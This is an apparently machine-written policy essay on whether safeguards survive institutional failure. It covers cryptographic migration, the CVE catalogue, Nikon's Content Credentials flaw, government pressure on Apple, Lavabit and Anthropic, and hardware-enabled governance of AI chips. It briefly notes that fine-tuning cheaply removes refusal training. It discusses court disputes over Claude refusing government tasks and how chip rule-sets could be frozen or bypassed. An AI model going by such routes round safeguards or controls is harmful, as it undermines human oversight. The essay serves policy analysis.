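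Outsiders have tried to work out which methods are affected. Valsorda suspects elliptic curves with 256-bit keys, including P-256, which is common on the web. The NSA's list of methods that operators should look for in their systems includes these curves but not RSA or P-384, a larger curve. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA recommended P-384 and long RSA keys before the discovery.

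Two more pieces of evidence support Valsorda. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that the NSA would tolerate 2,048-bit RSA keys in some old equipment, although they are weaker than P-256 by NIST's usual estimates. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027 but will continue to trust their 2,048-bit RSA keys. The most likely explanation is that P-256 is now the weaker of the two, but the public doesn't know what it would cost to break.

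Secrecy gives defenders time, but it also leaves system maintainers guessing what to fix first. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, posted one short statement that named no methods. The statement did promise a faster timetable for retiring old ones. He fears that a panicked migration will cause outages. Keeping the attack secret seems sensible, but withholding the names of the methods probably achieves less now that anyone can read Valsorda's guess and Google's deadline.

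The web should cope with that deadline. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, counted about one in four current web certificates as affected, but nearly all of them expire before March. Certificate authorities will issue the replacements under different keys, and most website owners won't notice. Expiry dates caused trouble for old PCs with Secure Boot, but here they will help by retiring most of the old certificates automatically.

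### A safeguard that can't change its algorithm

Some hardware can't switch to post-quantum cryptography. Many PCs have a small security chip, called a TPM, that stores keys and can prove which machine it is in. Garrett says that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA. Their owners can switch from P-256 to RSA, but RSA is much slower on these chips and isn't post-quantum either.

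If an AI chip had P-256 permanently built into its licence check, anyone who worked out the secret key could sign licences for unlimited computation. Splitting the key among seven honest people wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker wouldn't need their shares. Replacing the key wouldn't help either, since the same attack would work on the new one.

One remedy for aging cryptography is to make the algorithm replaceable. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calls this agility and considers it a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one method. But whoever can replace the algorithm can probably also install one that accepts everything. Agility also doesn't help a chip whose maker has closed, unless someone else can write and sign the update.

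If a designer must fix the algorithm for decades, requiring two signatures that depend on unrelated mathematics would be safer, because an attacker would have to break both. One could use a hash-based method, whose security depends only on hashes being hard to reverse or match. These signatures are large, often several thousand bytes, but that matters little for a licence the chip checks every few months. HAWK shows the risk of choosing a newer method just because it is compact.

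### Changing the algorithm of the internet's root key

The internet's root key has used RSA since 2010. ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2026) sets out a plan to move it to P-256, which makes much shorter signatures. The plan shows that a careful migration takes a long time even when the institutions are healthy and under no time pressure.

| When | What happens | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
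| February to May 2026 | ICANN consults the public and confirms the plan | ICANN and outside experts |
| Until spring 2027 | Staff rewrite the ceremony scripts and key policies, and test the key-holding devices with the new method | IANA |
| From spring 2027 | The early phases begin, including a switch to shorter RSA keys for signing the directory | IANA and Verisign |
| One quarter | The directory carries new signatures, but not yet the new keys | Verisign, while others watch for failures |
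| About two years | Both root keys are in the directory | Makers and operators of resolvers |
| 70 days | The old root key stays in the directory, marked as revoked | IANA, and any resolver that still trusts the key |

The whole process should take about three years, so it would end around 2030.

New signatures have to appear before new keys because resolvers store answers for a while. A resolver that received the new key too early might reject an old stored answer because it lacks a new signature.

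The two-year phase is for resolvers that wait for a software release or for someone to change a setting by hand. Resolvers with automatic updates don't need nearly that long. When ICANN's security advisers asked why the phase couldn't end as soon as enough resolvers were ready, ICANN replied that its measurements weren't reliable enough. After the 2018 root key change, use of the old key seemed to fall and then gradually rose again.

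Commenters objected most to the shorter RSA keys, which would have 1,536 bits instead of 2,048. They said these keys would be between 65,000 and 4 million times easier to break. ICANN wants shorter keys because answers from the directory can become unreliable or slow above 1,232 bytes, and for a time each answer will need both kinds of signature. It replied to the objectors that each key is exposed for only about 110 days, which is too short to break one with current capabilities. That was a fair reply in May, but codebreaking has advanced quickly since then.

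The consultation received 12 responses, and ICANN noted a lack of input from the makers and operators of resolvers, who have to do much of the work.

The choice of P-256 now looks doubtful. ICANN confirmed the choice seven months before the December announcements, and just before the plan is due to start, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256. Chrome's rule doesn't apply to the root key, but if Valsorda is right, ICANN would spend three years moving from RSA to something weaker. It could keep RSA longer, which Valsorda thinks might be fine as a stopgap, or go straight to a post-quantum method. But Ivezic (2026), in *Cloudflare Adds Post-Quantum DNSSEC to 1.1.1.1 Resolver*, reports that one leading post-quantum signature takes 2,420 bytes, almost twice ICANN's limit for a whole answer. Before ICANN could switch, somebody would have to change how the directory delivers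 its answers, or find a smaller signature that survives attacks like the one on HAWK.

### The catalogue of software flaws

Repairs also depend on shared lists. If each company had its own name for a flaw, an administrator couldn't easily tell whether two warnings were about the same flaw. Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue has given publicly known flaws a number. The xz backdoor, for example, is CVE-2024-3094. Several hundred software makers and research groups assign the numbers, and security scanners use them to match the programs on a computer to known flaws.

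MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the catalogue with money from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the catalogue's board that its contract would expire the next day. Old records would have remained available, but new flaws might have gone without numbers. Scanners would then have kept reporting vulnerable programs as clean, and many users would have had no reason to doubt the results.

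CISA extended the contract at the last moment, for 11 months, until March 2026. Some board members announced a foundation that they hoped would end the catalogue's dependence on a single government, and the European Union opened its own database of flaws the following month. The catalogue has continued since the extension ended, but it still seems to depend mainly on US government money.

A second database is a useful backup if both use the same number for each flaw. If they don't, losing the main catalogue would leave administrators to reconcile several partial lists. This would be hardest on people who run abandoned software. If a school's filter company has closed, a scanner that uses the catalogue may be the school's only way to learn of a new flaw in the filter's dependencies.

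### Content Credentials and Nikon's certificates

Content Credentials is the public name for the signed records that C2PA's standard attaches to pictures. Checking a certificate against C2PA's list of trusted authorities can confirm who issued it, but not whether the camera that uses it works properly.

In August 2025 Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera. Within weeks a photographer, Adam Horshack, found that its multiple-exposure mode could combine an unsigned picture from the memory card with a new exposure and sign the result. This let him get a genuine signature on a picture the camera hadn't taken, including one made by AI. The cryptography was sound and nobody had stolen a key. In September Nikon suspended the service and revoked all the certificates it had issued.

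The revocation affected honest photographers as well as forgers, because their pictures carried certificates from the same service. It may also have missed some forgeries, because the time-stamps that let a signature outlast its issuer also make a bad signature harder to withdraw. Software that relies on a time-stamp and doesn't check online for later revocations could still accept a forged picture signed before Nikon revoked the certificates.

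Time-stamps age as well, since they are signatures themselves. Someone who breaks the method behind them can make a new fake and date it to 2025. An archive can prevent this by adding a new time-stamp with a stronger method while the old one is still secure, which proves that the picture existed before the old method was broken. It would need to do this again before each later method is broken. A national library might manage that for its collection, but few families will do it for their photographs.

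### Planning for an agency to fail

NIST and the CVE catalogue both rely on one national government, as do many proposed rules for AI. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that lawmakers should plan for the possibility that the responsible agency becomes hostile or stops working. The essay borrows the engineering idea of graceful degradation, which lets an aircraft land after an engine fails. For the US, it recommends spreading power and expertise beyond the executive branch and writing them into statute, so that a new president can't remove them with an order.

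Asterisk's best-developed example concerns whistleblowers. An engineer who sees a model show dangerous abilities in testing may have no legal protection for reporting it, because existing protections mostly cover breaches of the law and few laws apply to AI. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also cover reports of serious dangers. Someone punished for such a report would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department reached no final decision within 180 days. A hostile department could therefore delay a case for only six months, though Asterisk concedes that the department could also rush out a badly reasoned decision before the deadline.

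The essay also suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress independent technical advice from 1972 until Congress defunded it in 1995. Legislatures, then, abandon institutions too. A more ambitious proposal is a federally funded network of technical experts to help state attorneys general, other state regulators and courts. According to the Asterisk essay, this would probably need a Democratic president and a Democratic majority in at least one house of Congress. The network would be based at the Federal Trade Commission, which an unfriendly president might weaken, so it would keep some of the dependence it is supposed to remove.

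According to the essay, one drawback of spreading authority is that it can slow down a good government as well as a bad one. This matters in a cryptographic migration. If P-256 is failing, Google can set one date for every certificate authority Chrome trusts, which would work better than fifty states setting different dates. Graceful degradation seems better suited to oversight, where a second investigator can take over from the first, than to standards that work only if everyone follows the same one. Even for oversight, it solves only part of the problem. A court can protect an engineer who reports that a filter has stopped working, but someone still has to repair the filter.

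## Can a government make a developer remove a safeguard?

Courts and agencies can protect a safeguard, but they sometimes want it removed. Police may want to read a suspect's files, or an army may want to use an AI model for something its developer forbids. State compulsion is a government's use of legal orders to make a company change, weaken or hand over control of a safeguard. Governments can also pressure a company without a legal order, for example by refusing to buy its products.

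A government can pressure a developer mainly by ordering it to write new software, ordering it to hand over keys or data, banning it from offering a protection, or excluding it from government business. A design that defeats one of these methods may be useless against the others.

### Apple and the FBI

In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone one of them had used, but didn't know the passcode. The phone's software slowed down repeated guesses and could erase its data after ten wrong ones. On 16 February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write a special version of the software without these protections, so that a computer could enter the guesses. At about 12 guesses a second, the computer would try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in under 15 minutes.

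The FBI needed Apple because iPhones run only system software that Apple has signed. The order relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue the orders they need to do their work. Apple objected that Congress had never allowed courts to force a company's engineers to work for the government, and that criminals might get hold of the tool once it existed.

The courts never settled the matter. Someone outside the government showed the FBI another way into the phone, and the Justice Department withdrew its request on 28 March. A judge in New York had refused a similar request in a drug case a month earlier, but no appeals court ruled on either request.

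It is therefore still unclear whether a US court could order an AI developer to train the refusals out of a model. Courts applying the All Writs Act consider how much work an order would take. On that point, an AI developer would have a weaker case than Apple, which estimated that complying would take six to ten people two to four weeks. Fine-tuning can undo refusal training much faster and for very little money.

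### The keys to Lavabit

Complying with an order to hand over a key takes even less work. Lavabit was a small encrypted email service in Texas with about 400,000 customers. In the summer of 2013 the FBI wanted to monitor one of them, almost certainly Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had just leaked secrets from the National Security Agency. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, offered to collect that customer's data himself, but prosecutors wanted the secret keys that protected every customer's connection. A court ordered him to supply them.

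Levison first handed over the keys as 11 pages of tiny print. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he provided a usable copy, which he did two days later. He closed Lavabit the following day, ending the service for its customers.

Levison had the keys because his servers needed them. An AI developer holds its models' weights, its customers' recent conversations and the key that signs its updates for a similar reason. A government that got the signing key could use it to sign its own updates, as a thief could, without help from the company's engineers.

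### Britain and Apple's encrypted backups

Apple's Advanced Data Protection avoids Lavabit's problem. It is an optional setting for iCloud, which stores customers' backups and files. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) explains that the setting creates and keeps the encryption keys on customers' own devices. Apple never has the keys, so it can't read the files even if a court orders it to.

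The British government responded with a technical capability notice, an order that requires a company to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The government demanded that Apple keep its access to the content of iCloud accounts. Apple couldn't obey the notice and still offer a setting that locked Apple out, even though the notice didn't explicitly ban encryption. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the setting in Britain, so customers there lost the protection even though Apple hadn't built the government a back door.

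For almost two years the government wouldn't confirm that the notice existed. Privacy International and three other claimants, including the civil liberties group Liberty, filed a complaint in March 2025 (*About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*). On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases, confirmed that Apple had received a notice. The government had argued that even confirming this would harm national security. *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges thought anyone with "even a passing interest" already knew.

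The tribunal hasn't yet considered whether the notice is lawful. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that a hearing is likely in the first half of 2027 and that the government hasn't published the notice's contents. In late November 2026, customers outside Britain could still turn on the setting.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

Governments have used the fourth kind of pressure, exclusion from government business, more openly than any other against an AI developer's restrictions. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes in detail what went wrong.

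Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could identify a target and launch a weapon without a person making the decision. The Pentagon accepted these terms for about two years. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

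That autumn the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to put Claude on a new platform. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal decisions, and that existing law wasn't written to account for how much surveillance AI would make possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

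On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which excludes a supplier from government systems on security grounds, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the government require companies to supply what national defence needs. It was odd to make both threats, because the first treated Claude as a danger and the second treated it as indispensable.

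Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk label and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. The following day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here".

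### What the government did and didn't compel

The government didn't make Anthropic retrain Claude, hand over its weights or sign an altered version. Nothing in the court's account suggests that Hegseth carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. The government came closest to a direct order when Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company wasn't helpful during its phase-out.

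The rest of the pressure was commercial. Anthropic estimated that if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for work with the US Food and Drug Administration that was unrelated to weapons.

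Anthropic kept its two restrictions, so the pressure failed in a narrow sense. But the restrictions applied only to Claude. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon with AI. In a leaked memo, Amodei reportedly dismissed that agreement's safety measures as "safety theater". Whether or not he was right, the Pentagon could get a capable model without accepting Anthropic's terms.

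### The ruling in California

As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, Hegseth had applied the label under two statutes, so the company had to bring two cases. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled most of them unlawful on 27 August.

The statute in Lin's case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She read this to mean covert acts, such as hidden code. Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and being stubborn about a contract doesn't make a supplier an adversary.

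The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that it couldn't, because Anthropic can't see the prompts or change a model after delivering it to the Pentagon's systems. The government then argued that Anthropic might sabotage a later version. Lin pointed out that many suppliers could do that, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

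Lin concluded that the government's real motive was to punish Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In its own memo, the Pentagon said the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The procedure was also flawed. The statute required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures, and she found no sign that he had. The Pentagon's rules required its intelligence office to assess the risk, but the assessment came from Michael, who was also negotiating the contract.

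The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding military contractors to deal with Anthropic. Lin didn't require anyone to buy Claude, though, and the Pentagon could still choose another supplier through normal procurement.

### The ruling in Washington

The second case went straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The court had already refused in April to suspend the label while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a conflict.

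On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the label by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Gregory Katsas writing the opinion. The case concerns a 2018 statute with broader wording, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or deny its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology industry group, explains how important those verbs were to the ruling. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Neither requires bad intentions, so the ruling depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

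The majority thought the Pentagon had good reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed, because the restrictions Anthropic trains into its models had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested. The majority also pointed to a dispute about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation.

Those incidents look less serious in Lin's account. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the case of the overseas operation, an Anthropic executive apparently asked another supplier about Claude's use. Before the Pentagon applied the label, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection.

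On free speech, the majority relied on the order of events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that Anthropic had called for limits on AI for years, and that the Pentagon had responded with contracts. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused a term that the department considered essential. The majority also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to reply.

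Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress had written the statute to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception, and that the majority's reading would make a contractor a security risk simply for enforcing its contract. Because she thought the statute didn't authorise the label, she didn't consider the free speech claim.

### Where the dispute stands

Both courts could be right about the statutes, because "an adversary" is narrower than "any person", but their explanations of the motive conflict. Lin's fits the evidence better. The majority has a good point that the refusal came just before the punishment. But Anthropic's restrictions had been in the Pentagon's terms for two years without causing alarm, and a purely contractual problem wouldn't explain the memo's complaints about the press.

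The Washington ruling probably matters more for safeguards in general, because the majority counted Claude's trained refusals as part of the risk. By that reasoning, the government can exclude a developer because its model refuses requests as intended. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Katsas worried about Claude's unpredictability and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The same is true of every large language model, so these concerns would give the Pentagon a reason to exclude any AI supplier it disagreed with.

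On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. By 20 November, the full court hadn't announced whether it would rehear the case. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

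For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the systems contractors run for it. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's other business, including sales to military contractors for unrelated work.

### Could a vendor make itself unable to comply?

Engineers often propose that a company design its product so that the company can't weaken it, even if ordered to. Based on the four cases, this seems to work against only some kinds of pressure.

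| Pressure | Case | What the government wanted from the company | Would being unable to comply have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to write software | Apple and the FBI, 2016 | A signed update without the passcode protections | Yes, if the phone had refused updates without its passcode |
| Order to hand over keys | Lavabit, 2013 | Keys from its servers | Yes, if only customers had held the keys |
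| Ban on a protection | Apple and Britain, 2025 | Continued access to customers' files | No, because Apple's inability was the government's complaint |
| Exclusion from business | Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Agreement to new contract terms | No, because a company can always agree to a contract |

The approach works best for stored data. If customers generate the keys on their own devices and the company never receives a copy, it can't comply with an order to hand them over. This protection doesn't depend on whether the company is willing to fight in court or can afford to, and a later owner couldn't hand over the keys either. But as the British case shows, a government that can't get the keys may still be able to stop the company from offering the design to anyone else in the country.

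A safeguard that accepts updates from its developer is usually vulnerable to government orders. A government could order the company behind a school chatbot's filter to sign an update that lets official propaganda through or reports pupils who ask about protests. The school's software would install it because the signature would be genuine.

Apple customers' devices keep the keys to their backups, but Apple writes the software on those devices, and a future update could copy the keys to Apple. Requiring a passcode before each update would protect a locked phone in a police laboratory, but not an owner who enters the passcode because the update looks routine.

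Ruling out updates would also prevent repairs. A threshold scheme with key holders in several countries would at least prevent any one government from getting an update signed alone. Some proposals would divide control of AI chips among governments in a similar way. But a government might order a change so small that the key holders would approve it as ordinary maintenance.

Another option is to make secret changes difficult. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles some AI requests from iPhones, publicly logs the software its servers run, and the phones are supposed to send data only to servers running logged software. A government could still order Apple to change the software, but outside researchers would have a chance to notice. This would be most useful against orders like the British one, which depended on secrecy. It wouldn't have helped against the Pentagon's demands, which were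 public.

### Hosted models, open weights and Claude Gov

A developer that hosts its own model runs the model and its filters every day, so it can hardly make itself unable to comply with a government order. Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same day.

Publishing a model's weights protects the public's access to it if a government tries to take it away, but doesn't prevent a government from misusing it. An order to the developer to weaken the refusals would not change existing copies, but a government that wants a model without refusals can download a copy and do the fine-tuning itself.

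Claude Gov, the version of Claude that the Pentagon used, falls between the two. Anthropic supplies the model, but it can't see how the Pentagon uses it or shut it down. This lack of access helped Anthropic in the California case, since it refuted the claim that the company might sabotage a military operation, but it also meant that Anthropic couldn't enforce its own restrictions. According to Lin's order, the ban on surveillance and autonomous weapons was purely contractual. Anthropic probably wouldn't have known if the Pentagon had quietly ignored it.

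If a vendor keeps enough control to stop misuse, a government can therefore seize that control or treat it as a threat. But a vendor that gives up control can only limit use through promises it can't check.

The Pentagon could test each new Claude model before using it, but the government still worried that Anthropic might secretly train one to follow the company's moral views. Customers who worry about a government tampering with an update have much the same problem, because neither they nor the Pentagon can read a model's weights and see everything its maker trained it to do.

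### Should a company be able to say no?

Whether a developer should be able to resist a government is a separate question from whether it can. The case for resistance is that governments sometimes abuse their power, and AI could make that much easier. Mass surveillance used to need thousands of people to listen to calls and read letters, and some of them might refuse or tell a journalist. With a model, a small staff could do the same work. If the model or its developer refuses, some of the protection those people provided survives.

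The phrase "all lawful uses" does not rule out abuse. Governments often interpret the law in their own favour, sometimes in secret, and Amodei complained that surveillance law was out of date. An unlawful programme may run for years before a court stops it.

The case against Anthropic is that nobody elected it. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The majority of the appeals court in Washington took a similar view, holding that the President and the Secretary of War must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals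 court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

The objection is also practical. According to Michael, Anthropic said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. An officer under fire shouldn't have to wait for a software company's approval. The next company to insist on its principles might also have much worse ones than Anthropic's, and an owner who sympathised with a hostile country could describe a restriction as a matter of conscience.

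This is a good argument for letting the Pentagon buy from somebody else, which Anthropic never disputed, but a weaker one for punishing the company afterwards. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns. A company can't veto much if its customer can replace it within six months. The objection would be stronger if one developer's model were so far ahead that the military couldn't do without it, because that developer's terms of use would then work almost like a law that no legislature had passed.

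Anthropic published its reasons, and the Pentagon knew the terms when it signed. A restriction hidden in the weights would be much harder to defend, even if the developer meant well, because elected officials couldn't contest it or choose a different supplier. A design that leaves the vendor unable to comply with a government demand should be public for the same reason.

### How law can support a safeguard

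The law can also give a company reasons to keep a safeguard. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and to protect the models against theft. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can test a model, require changes, restrict its sale or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

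A developer that removed a safeguard at another government's request would therefore risk losing its European customers. That risk gives it a commercial reason to resist and an argument to make in court. But it could keep the safeguard in Europe and remove it elsewhere, just as Apple withdrew its encrypted backups only in Britain. The Act also doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't have settled a dispute like Anthropic's in Europe.

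A later government could misuse laws that require developers to maintain safeguards. A regulator that can require changes to a model needs the power to decide which changes make it safer. The government could appoint regulators who interpret "risk" to include criticism of its policies. Courts would still review their decisions, but the developer would already have built the means to comply.

The law could instead limit what officials may demand. A US statute from 1994 requires phone companies to be able to carry out wiretaps, but it bars officials from dictating the design of the companies' equipment. It also doesn't require a company to decrypt a customer's messages unless the company supplied the encryption and has what it needs to undo it. A similar rule for AI would protect developers who had made themselves unable to comply. But it would frustrate some legitimate investigations, which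 is why police forces tend to oppose such rules.

Procedural requirements can protect a company when a government acts in haste, but not in every court. Lin relied partly on the duty to consider less drastic measures when she struck down the label. The 2018 statute contains a similar duty, but the majority in Washington still upheld the label.

For surveillance and autonomous weapons, the most useful law would restrict the government directly. If Congress prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans with AI, the ban would apply whichever model the Pentagon bought. It would also answer Thayer's objection, because elected representatives would have set the limit. A later Congress could repeal the ban, but only by a public vote, and no company would have to risk billions of dollars to keep it in place.

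## Can AI chips enforce rules after the body that set them has gone?

A rule built into AI chips would stay in every chip already sold until somebody with the right keys changed it, even if a legislature repealed the law behind it. Such a safeguard could therefore outlast the institutions that created it. The most developed proposal is for what Petrie and colleagues call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. It is meant for countries that would limit their own AI development if they could be sure their rivals were doing the same, but that don't trust one another or any outside inspector to verify this.

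Three reports describe the proposal. Two of them are *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), which covers the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), which covers agreements between countries.

### The five parts

A second processor, called the guarantee processor, would inspect whatever goes in and out of an AI chip. Training a large model takes thousands of AI chips, and each one on its own seems to be doing ordinary multiplication, so the guarantee processors would have to share records. To count the operations used to train a model, each would keep a log with a separate entry for every contributing chip and send the log along with the data. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations, and a second adds 1,000 and sends the result back. If the logs held only a running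 total, the first chip's guarantee processor would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Separate entries prevent this double counting and give the correct total of 3,000.

The walls of the tamper-resistant enclosure around both chips could contain a fine conducting mesh whose electrical properties change if someone drills through it. The device would then erase its secret keys, and could also destroy the AI chip with a voltage surge. A battery would keep the sensors working while the machine was unplugged.

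The rules would be software on the guarantee processor. One rule might stop a training run at a certain number of operations unless the model had passed a safety test. Such rules are better suited to regulating the size and method of training than to preventing misuse, because the processor can't detect what people will do with the results. A search for flaws in a bank's software is much the same computation whether the user wants to fix them or exploit them.

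Attestation is a signed statement by a piece of hardware about what it is and what software it is running. A company could use it to prove to a foreign government that a model had taken less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the model. Countries could use the chips for attestation alone and leave enforcement to diplomacy.

The last part is the update process. The guarantee processor would accept new rules only if the required parties had signed them, and each set of rules would have an expiry date so that owners couldn't keep using an old set they preferred.

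Nobody seems to have built the whole system, although some of its parts have commercial relatives.

| Part | What exists | What is only designed |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor | Security processors inside AI chips, and open-source designs for similar ones | A processor that can check a whole training run against a set of rules |
| Enclosure | Sealed cases for small cryptographic devices | A case that resists a government laboratory and lets out more than a kilowatt of heat |
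| Rules | Counters in Nvidia's H100 chip that record its operations | Limits based on such counters that the owner can't alter |
| Attestation | Signed reports from the H100 about its software | Reports on how a model was trained that rival governments would accept |
| Updates | Firmware signed by the manufacturer | Rules that several governments must sign |

An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), predicted compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari still classed secure counting of operations as needing research. Shared control of training runs had no prototype, and Ansari classed it as speculative.

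Related commercial technologies also depend on their makers. Census Labs' *challenging the boundaries of cc* describes a test of attestation on H100 chips that used verification services run by Intel and Nvidia. The basic process worked, but the way the hardware signed its reports concentrated trust in those vendors.

### Who may change the rules?

In the simplest arrangement Aarne and Petrie consider, a few major states or blocs would each hold a key, and all of them would have to sign any change. The main alternative is a vote, in which a set number of signatures is enough. The table compares these two arrangements and two refinements for an agreement with seven members.

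| Arrangement | A member leaves or ceases to exist | Two members merge | Members fall out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven must sign | No further changes without that member's key | The merged body holds two keys, and there is one fewer independent check | Any member can freeze the rules |
| Any five of seven | Changes are still possible after two losses, but not three | The merged body has two votes and needs one ally to block a change | Three members can freeze the rules, or five can outvote two |
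| Any five can also change the membership | Five remaining members can appoint a replacement | Five votes can cancel the spare key | Five members can expel the other two |
| Changes that permanently limit later ones | The limits stay | The limits stay | Neither side can remove the limits, even if both later want to |

A country that withdrew from the treaty would still have its key in the chips, so it could refuse to sign changes the remaining members wanted, or demand a concession in return for its signature. A country that broke up would be harder to deal with. When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, Russia took over its seat on the United Nations Security Council and the other members accepted this. A chip can only check the key, so it would accept a signature from whoever held the Soviet one. That might be the new government or a general, or the key might be lost. Ansari lists unresponsive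 signatories among the open questions.

Losing members also changes the balance of power among those that remain. If two of the seven disappear, a rule that any five must sign now requires all five remaining members to sign, so each gains a veto.

Expiry dates make disputes more dangerous, because every chip would stop if the members couldn't agree on new rules before the old ones ran out. Aarne and Petrie worry that a country might secretly bypass the restrictions on its own chips, then refuse to sign anything and so disable everyone else's. They suggest letting some fraction of the members extend the existing rules. If one signature were enough to extend them, a member could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for a hidden data centre. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but a few members could then threaten a shutdown again.

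Aarne and Petrie give a reason members might stay in the agreement. In their simple model of two rival blocs, both keep to it if they see at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe in an unrestrained race. This holds provided that winning isn't far more attractive than the existing balance of power and that breaking the agreement first doesn't make victory nearly certain. But the model assumes two permanent players, so it is weak evidence about an agreement whose members can collapse or split.

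### A quorum that can change the quorum

In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), who originated the idea, calls for "a quorum to change the quorum". This would let an agreement start with one government or a few and add others later without new chips. The members could also replace one that had gone, provided they acted in time. If appointing a member took five of seven signatures, the remaining four couldn't appoint anyone once three had disappeared. Yearly replacement of people who hold shares of a key is so important for the same reason.

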